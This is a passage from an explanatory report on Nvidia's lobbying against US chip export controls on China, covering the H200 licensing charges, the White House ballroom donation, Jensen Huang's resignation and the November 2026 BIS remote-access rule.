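A favourable decision followed each of the first three meetings, so it is reasonable to think Huang influenced Trump, though the timing can't show how much. Reuters' *Jensen Huang Held White House, Capitol Meetings on Export Controls* (2025) confirmed through one source that the two men discussed export controls on 3 December. But the administration had been considering H200 sales since at least November, after Trump agreed a trade truce with China's leader, Xi Jinping. Trump may have wanted to approve the chip as part of that relationship, whatever Huang said.

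The Beijing trip brought Nvidia no visible gain from either government, and critics used it against Huang. In June 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained that Huang had found time for the Mar-a-Lago dinner, a trip to meet Xi and a private dinner with Republican senators, but not for a public hearing. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026) noted that he had declined to testify on 11 June.

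Some Republicans were sceptical too. After Huang met a group of Republicans in December 2025, Senator John Kennedy said Huang's financial stake made him an unsuitable adviser on China, according to The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*. Senator Mike Rounds called the discussion "healthy".

### What Nvidia spent on lobbying

American companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. Nvidia spent $4.9 million in 2025, seven times as much as in 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cited Bloomberg. Quiver Quantitative, a website that tracks these filings, published Nvidia's total for the last quarter of 2025, and Issue One, a political reform group, published the one for the second quarter of 2026.

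| Period | Nvidia's lobbying spending |
|---|---|
| 2024 | About $0.7 million |
| 2025 | $4.9 million |
| October to December 2025 | $1.46 million |
| April to June 2026 | $1.25 million |

If Nvidia spent at the same rate throughout 2026, its total would be about $5 million. The large increase therefore came in 2025, and spending then levelled off. U.S. Senate records also list Nvidia as the client of an outside lobbying firm, effective 14 August 2025, the month the 15% demand became public.

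Nvidia still spent much less on lobbying than other large technology companies. In 2025 Meta spent $26.3 million, Amazon $17.9 million and Microsoft $9.4 million. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* suggested that the government had rewarded the big spenders and gave the reversal on chip sales to China as an example. Nvidia doesn't fit that explanation well, because it got the reversal while spending less than a fifth as much as Meta.

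The totals are a rough guide to Nvidia's effort on China. They include lobbying on quantum computing, energy and workforce policy, and Huang also argued against separate AI laws in each US state during his December 2025 visit. But they leave out gifts such as Nvidia's donation to the White House ballroom, which was about five times its 2025 lobbying spending.

### Which bills did Nvidia oppose?

Nvidia campaigned most openly against the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and certain other countries. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025.

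Nvidia argued that the GAIN AI Act addressed a problem that did not exist, because the company did not deprive American customers to supply foreign ones. It also compared the bill to the AI Diffusion rule. The National (2025) reported that Huang met members of the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December and pushed them to remove a provision that would make sales to China harder. Congress left the act out of the final defence bill that month.

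Nvidia only partly succeeded. BIS put a similar protection for American buyers into its January 2026 licensing rule, though only for chips that need a licence. The GAIN AI Act could also have made the requirement harder for a later administration to drop.

Nvidia's disclosure for the last quarter of 2025 also lists the Chip Security Act. The bill would require a way to check where controlled chips are after export, so officials could detect smuggling. Companies have to disclose which bills they lobby on, but not which side they take. Nvidia publicly argued that governments should not require hidden access or remote shut-off switches in chips, because attackers could exploit them and customers would stop trusting the product. A location check doesn't have to involve either, so this objection applies only to some ways of carrying out the bill.

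Nvidia has since developed its own software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling. Nvidia can cite this software to argue that a legal requirement is unnecessary, although a voluntary system gives the government less assurance.

The Chip Security Act was still pending when Nvidia filed that disclosure. Miller (2026) reports in *House panels release Jensen Huang transcript* that lawmakers were again pushing for export-control legislation in December 2026. Bills that Congress does not pass before its new term begins in January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

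### Had Nvidia called the rules outdated before?

Nvidia had used the word "outdated" at least once before, in its September 2026 statement on the RTX PRO 5500. The table compares the company's main public statements. The last column refers to the passages that news reports quoted.

| Date | Subject | Nvidia's main claims | "Outdated"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion rule | The rule is "unprecedented" and "misguided" and will weaken American competitiveness | No |
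| August 2025 | H20 licences | Licensed sales benefit the US economy, and American technology should become the global standard | No |
| January 2026 | H200 licensing rule | Letting American companies compete supports jobs and manufacturing | No |
| September 2026 | RTX PRO 5500 | US controls are outdated and cover old gaming products, and China limits imports too | Yes |
| October 2026 | The Chinese orders | US curbs are outdated | Yes |

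Nvidia claims in the first three statements that sales abroad are good for America, but complains only in the last two that the export curbs are outdated. In January 2025 it had made almost the opposite complaint, that the government was imposing an unprecedented rule. A company can object to both new and old rules, but together these complaints suggest that Nvidia's underlying objection is to losing sales.

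The September statement was also the first of these to put some of the blame on China.

"Outdated" may have been politically convenient as well. Finkle had attacked the Biden administration by name, but by October 2026 some of the rules that limited Nvidia were Trump's, including the memory limit of April 2025, and Nvidia still wanted his help. Calling the rules outdated directs attention to the people who wrote the first ones in 2022 and away from Trump. This is an inference from the timing, as Nvidia has not given it as its reason.

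The October comment seems to restate Nvidia's usual position. Nvidia did not ask BIS to raise the computing limit of 4,800, remove the memory limit or allow the B300. Its September complaint about gaming products came closer to a request, because it implied that BIS should exempt cards several years old. That exemption would not have helped Nvidia sell the RTX PRO 5500, because the card needed no licence.

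The comment was vague, but Nvidia may still have had a detailed proposal, which it would be unlikely to include in a short response to a reporter. Huang's bargaining over the 25% and Nvidia's part in the talks on H200 conditions show that the company could be very specific when it spoke to officials directly.

### Are the export charges legal?

Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, challenged the charges after Huang and Teter testified in early December 2026. "They were trying to do something illegal," he told the television channel MS NOW. *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony* (Palmer, 2026) reports Meeks's argument that Trump wanted a share of the H20 revenue, that Teter objected, and that officials then devised a regulation that would let the government collect money on the H200.

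Teter's transcript supports the first part. He cited two legal obstacles to the 15%. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the chip controls, bars the government from charging a fee for considering export licence applications. Meeks told ABC News that Teter had called the original arrangement "illegal and unconstitutional".

Huang answered that the 25% charge is different. "It is not a revenue share, and it's not an agreement," he said, calling it a regulation, as quoted in ABC News' *‘This is only the beginning’* (2026). This addresses Teter's complaint that the H20 demand had no basis in regulation, but it cannot settle the constitutional question, because a regulation can't authorise what the Constitution forbids.

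In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200, with exemptions for chips meant for use in the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China incur the tariff when they enter the US. This makes the charge a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows, and Congress has given presidents power to set tariffs for national security reasons.

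Meeks's objection is still serious. If the tariff falls mainly on chips about to be re-exported, a court could decide that it is really a tax on exports, or it could accept the tariff as written. Nvidia has little reason to sue, since it would be challenging the arrangement that opened the Chinese market to the H200.

As Gooding noted, Teter's evidence does not establish that the government collected any money unlawfully. The White House had sent Teter's lawyers an instruction about executive privilege, the president's power to keep some communications confidential, but Teter said it had not limited his answers.

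Neither charge applies to the RTX PRO 5500. The dispute still weakens the official case for the controls, because a 25% payment does not make an H200 less useful to the Chinese military. It also complicates Nvidia's criticism, because the company called the rules outdated after helping to shape one of the newest.

### How large was the ballroom donation?

Meeks also questioned Nvidia's $25 million gift to the ballroom that Trump is building at the White House with private donations. Huang confirmed the amount to the Senate Banking Committee, and it matches a donor list obtained by The Washington Post. *Comcast and Jeff Yass each gave millions to Trump’s ballroom, report says* (2026) relayed the list, on which Nvidia and Apple tied for the largest contribution.

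The summary of Shilov (2026), *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*, put the donation at $25 billion. This is clearly a mistake, because all the donors on the Post's list together had committed $333 million. $25 billion would also have been almost all of the $26.4 billion profit that Nvidia reported for a full quarter in August 2025.

The request for a donation to Trump's ballroom came in October 2025, while Nvidia was waiting for Trump's decision on chip sales to China. Huang testified that "someone from the White House contacted someone on my team" and that Trump had not asked him personally. The caller described what other donors had given, and Nvidia's board chose the top level, according to Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026). NBC News, citing one unnamed source, identified the caller as Meredith O'Rourke,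 a Trump fundraiser who works outside the government.

Nvidia had asked for anonymity, but Huang told reporters that month that he was "incredibly proud and delighted" to contribute, as NOTUS reported. He did not give the amount of the gift.

Meeks told reporters that the administration "had solicited a donation" and approved H200 sales within a couple of months of receiving it (The Asian Age, *US Lawmaker*, 2026). Huang replied that the donation and the export decision were "completely independent and unrelated", and an Nvidia spokesperson said the company's support for the country was independent of its business interests. A spokesperson for Trump and O'Rourke said the president "can't be bought".

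The sequence shows a conflict of interest but does not prove an exchange. Dozens of other donors gave money, and Trump had other reasons to approve the H200, including his truce with Xi. The conflict arises because the White House asked for money from a company whose access to a huge market depended on the president. Huang said that same month that the decision on Blackwell sales was Trump's, and he told investigators it "didn't occur to me" to call the request inappropriate. Trump also owns up to $62 million of Nvidia stock, according to Palmer.

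At the public hearing on 3 December, Warren made the broader accusation that Huang had endangered national security for years to raise Nvidia's profits (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang answered in his written evidence that national security came first and that Nvidia's responsibility was to comply with whatever policy the government set (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

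Meeks is due to become chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2027, which will give him control of its investigation. He said he had asked Huang to make Nvidia's employees and records available, and that Huang had agreed.

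## Did Nvidia keep to this position after October 2026?

In November 2026, Nvidia's conduct changed far more clearly than its argument against the curbs. Within four weeks of calling them "outdated", the company stopped shipping the H200 chips that the US government was willing to license, and its board took direct charge of export compliance. Jensen Huang, who had led the campaign for Chinese sales, also resigned in that period. His interim successor, Colette Kress, gave no reason for halting the H200 shipments. The halt did not cover the RTX PRO 5500.

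### The 51% demand

The first change affected chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. In early November, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies renting out its chips that they must earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China.

US rules did not yet require any such limit. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud did not fall under its export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent a B300 in Malaysia that Nvidia could not legally sell it in China. BIS's position was almost 18 years old, far older than the chip limits Nvidia complained about, and it benefited Nvidia.

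The 51% demand was fairly loose. A cloud company with 10,000 B300s could still earn 49% of its revenue from Chinese customers by renting them roughly 4,900 of the chips. Only partners that earned most of their revenue from China had to change their business. Nvidia may have hoped that a voluntary limit would prevent a stricter official one. It probably expected new rules, since Wiley Rein described the rule that followed as "long-awaited".

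### Huang's resignation

On 12 November, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president and chief executive. According to Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, board chair Harvey Jones attributed the departure to personal conduct that did not meet Nvidia's standards. Huang offered to return, but Jones said the board did not intend to reinstate him. Jones declined to take questions about the board's continuing investigation.

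One allegation against Huang, that he had an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, bears on export policy. Reuters reported the claim in a story reproduced as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, linked the woman to Megaspeed, a company that had bought Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. These remain allegations, and Jones did not mention export rules in the reason given.

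They still increased the political pressure on the company. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) described heightened scrutiny of Nvidia's sales to China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent demanded to know whether the company had knowingly helped restricted chips reach Chinese buyers, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Nvidia also lost its main negotiator, Huang, who had met Trump repeatedly and discussed the terms of H200 sales with him in person. No successor will start with that relationship. The board hired the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles to look for a permanent chief executive inside and outside the company, 刘蕊 reported for the Chinese news agency 财联社 in *英伟达财报电话会* (2026). The new chief executive could revive Huang's argument or drop it.

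### How the interim rule works

BIS filed an interim final rule on foreign access to advanced computing on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. An agency can apply this kind of rule before collecting public comments. BIS (2026) said in a press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

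Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the Huang scandal. The scandal may have affected the timing, but it can hardly explain the contents, because the document is 132 pages long and appeared four days after Huang resigned, and BIS had asked for comments on remote access as early as 2023.

The most detailed account of the rule is *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by another law firm, Morrison Foerster. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers controlled AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. The rule applies to customers with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and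 to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. A Chinese group therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

Dividing the threshold by the H200's TPP shows how low it is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758

A data centre can let Chinese customers use about 750 H200s, or fewer than 250 B300s, before new chips for it need a licence. The cloud company in the earlier example, with 4,900 B300s serving Chinese customers, would be at more than 19 times the threshold. Nvidia, with its 51% demand, had therefore allowed far more than the government did two weeks later.

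BIS counts linked data centres together, so operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting chips between them. Two linked sites that each rent 400 H200s to Chinese companies exceed the threshold, although neither would alone. The rule also covers changes of use. If chips were bought to serve European customers, a data centre needs a licence to later give Chinese customers access above the threshold, even if a different company bought the chips.

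Exporters also need a licence to send controlled AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because the US government considers it too likely that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Sales to qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report them.

| Who needs a licence | For what | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Exporters and later sellers of controlled AI chips, worldwide | Chips they know will serve Chinese companies above the threshold | 19 November 2026 |
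| Data centres that already provided that much computing power | Continuing the service | Within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
| Exporters to the five added countries | Controlled AI chips, unless a qualifying US company is the buyer | 19 November 2026 |

The BIS rule does formally remove most of the AI Diffusion rule, as Nvidia had wanted, but this changed little in practice because the administration was not enforcing it.

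Nvidia's customers also face some risk over past business. Morrison Foerster noted that BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies are "contestable". By 17 November, Nvidia was warning customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

### What Kress said about the H200

Kress announced on the company's 17 November earnings call that H200 sales to China had ended. "We are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China," she said, as quoted by AsiaOne. Hopper is the generation of chips that includes both the H200 and the weaker H20. Kress did not say whether the halt was permanent.

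Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products in the quarter that ended on 25 October, five days after the "outdated" comment became public. The figure excludes workstation cards, which need no licence, and chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

The Chinese sales made up 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. At the same rate they would have come to $9.6 billion a year, less than a fifth of the $50 billion that Huang had said the Chinese market could be worth.

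Kress added that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no licensed Hopper sales to China. Nvidia's August forecast had also assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China, but the company then sold $2.4 billion of them there. The new forecast is therefore weak evidence that sales have ended, much weaker than Kress's statement about shipments.

### Why did the shipments stop?

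Beijing's import limits are the most likely explanation. Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, but Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports. Nvidia had little reason to send more when, according to Reuters reporting cited by AsiaOne, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November to enter mainland China.

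Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. That many H200s have roughly the computing power of 33,000 RTX PRO 5500s, about 1% of the three million cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered.

The 600,000 chips are hard to match with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion had covered all of them, each would have sold for $4,000, about a third of the price of an RTX PRO 5500. Nvidia may have sold most of them in other quarters or not yet counted them as sales, or the reported number may be too high.

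Nvidia also had plenty of other customers. According to 刘蕊, Kress told investors that companies renting out older Hopper chips were renewing contracts at up to twice the original price. Chips that sell easily elsewhere are better business there, because those sales avoid a 25% charge and the conditions of a China licence.

Politics may have played a part too. The halt became public five days after Huang resigned and one day after BIS filed its rule. In *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Technopolis News interpreted the decision as a sign that Nvidia would rather lose billions than keep testing Washington's patience. But according to the same article, China had already been refusing most H200 deliveries, so Nvidia may have given up little by ending the sales.

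The interim rule could cost Nvidia more than the H200 halt. Technopolis News cited a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule would cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, roughly five to six times what a year of licensed Hopper sales would have brought in. Nvidia evidently expected other customers to make up the difference. On the same call, it raised its growth forecast for its 2028 financial year from 70% to about 75%, Kerravala reported.

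### The board's new committee

On the day of the earnings call, Nvidia announced a standing board committee on national security and export controls. Tao and Chi (2026) write in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* that Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams will report directly to the committee. Its members will include independent directors, outside advisers and lawyers. 刘蕊 reported that the committee is also meant to strengthen the company's contacts with the US government.

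The committee could make Nvidia more cautious about China. If compliance staff answer to directors, a future chief executive will find it harder to pursue Chinese sales as personally as Huang did. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology research institute in Beijing, told Tao and Chi that the company might start restricting itself and gradually lose its competitive edge.

But a committee that talks to the government can also lobby it, and setting one up doesn't commit Nvidia to any view of the rules. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Jones explaining the board's thinking in broad terms: "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". He described the restrictions as a condition the company has to live with, whereas in October Nvidia had described them as a mistake that the government should correct. The two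 views are compatible, but the tone is noticeably different.

### Southeast Asia and Beijing's threat

The interim rule soon affected Nvidia's business outside China. On 26 November, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) cited a report that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had been told to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. BIS had added these four countries and a fifth to its licence requirement a week earlier.

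A pause would make sense while exporters apply for licences and check who their customers serve. If the suspension covered every buyer, it went further than the rule, which exempts qualifying American companies with data centres in those countries.

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the rule on 17 November. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). It also complained that Washington was departing from what the two countries' leaders had agreed.

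Beijing could retaliate against Nvidia by withdrawing its approval of the RTX PRO 5500, much as it stopped import permits for the RTX 5090D V2 in May. That would hurt Chinese companies, which were about to lose much of their access to rented chips and whose demand Chinese chipmakers could not meet.

### Is the RTX PRO 5500 still going to China?

The evidence suggests that Nvidia still planned to sell the card to China after November. Kress ended shipments of licensed Hopper products, but the RTX PRO 5500 is a Blackwell card and needs no licence. A report in December still described plans to make millions of the cards, which would be strange if Nvidia were about to stop selling them to their largest known group of buyers.

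The interim rule doesn't appear to cover the card either. It applies to chips already on the US control list, which doesn't include workstation cards with a TPP below 4,800. A Chinese company could therefore fill a data centre in China or Malaysia with RTX PRO 5500s without reaching the new threshold. BIS could change this by deciding that Nvidia markets the card for data centres.

Nvidia had told customers to expect early samples in December. The early tests 정 described suggest that some Chinese companies had access to the card by then, but don't establish that Nvidia sent the samples on schedule.

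### Did the argument change as well?

Nvidia can follow the export curbs and still consider them outdated, so its compliance alone doesn't show what it believes. Its conduct is better evidence where it did more than the law required.

| Nvidia's step | Did US rules require it? |
|---|---|
| 51% limit for cloud partners, early November | No |
| End of licensed Hopper shipments, 17 November | No, the US government had approved sales |
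| Board committee, 17 November | No |
| Reported halt in Southeast Asia, late November | Partly, because most shipments there now need a licence |

Only the halt in Southeast Asia was due to legal pressure in the strict sense. Nvidia chose to take the other steps, but it was still under pressure because new rules were coming, its board was investigating its former chief executive, and Beijing was turning its chips away. None of these steps required Nvidia to accept that the curbs were right.

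Neither AsiaOne nor Tao and Chi quote Nvidia calling the curbs outdated on 17 November. This is weak evidence that Nvidia changed its mind, since executives on an earnings call five days after a scandal had good reason to avoid a dispute with Washington. Nvidia can still make its case formally, because BIS is accepting public comments on the interim rule until 19 January 2027.
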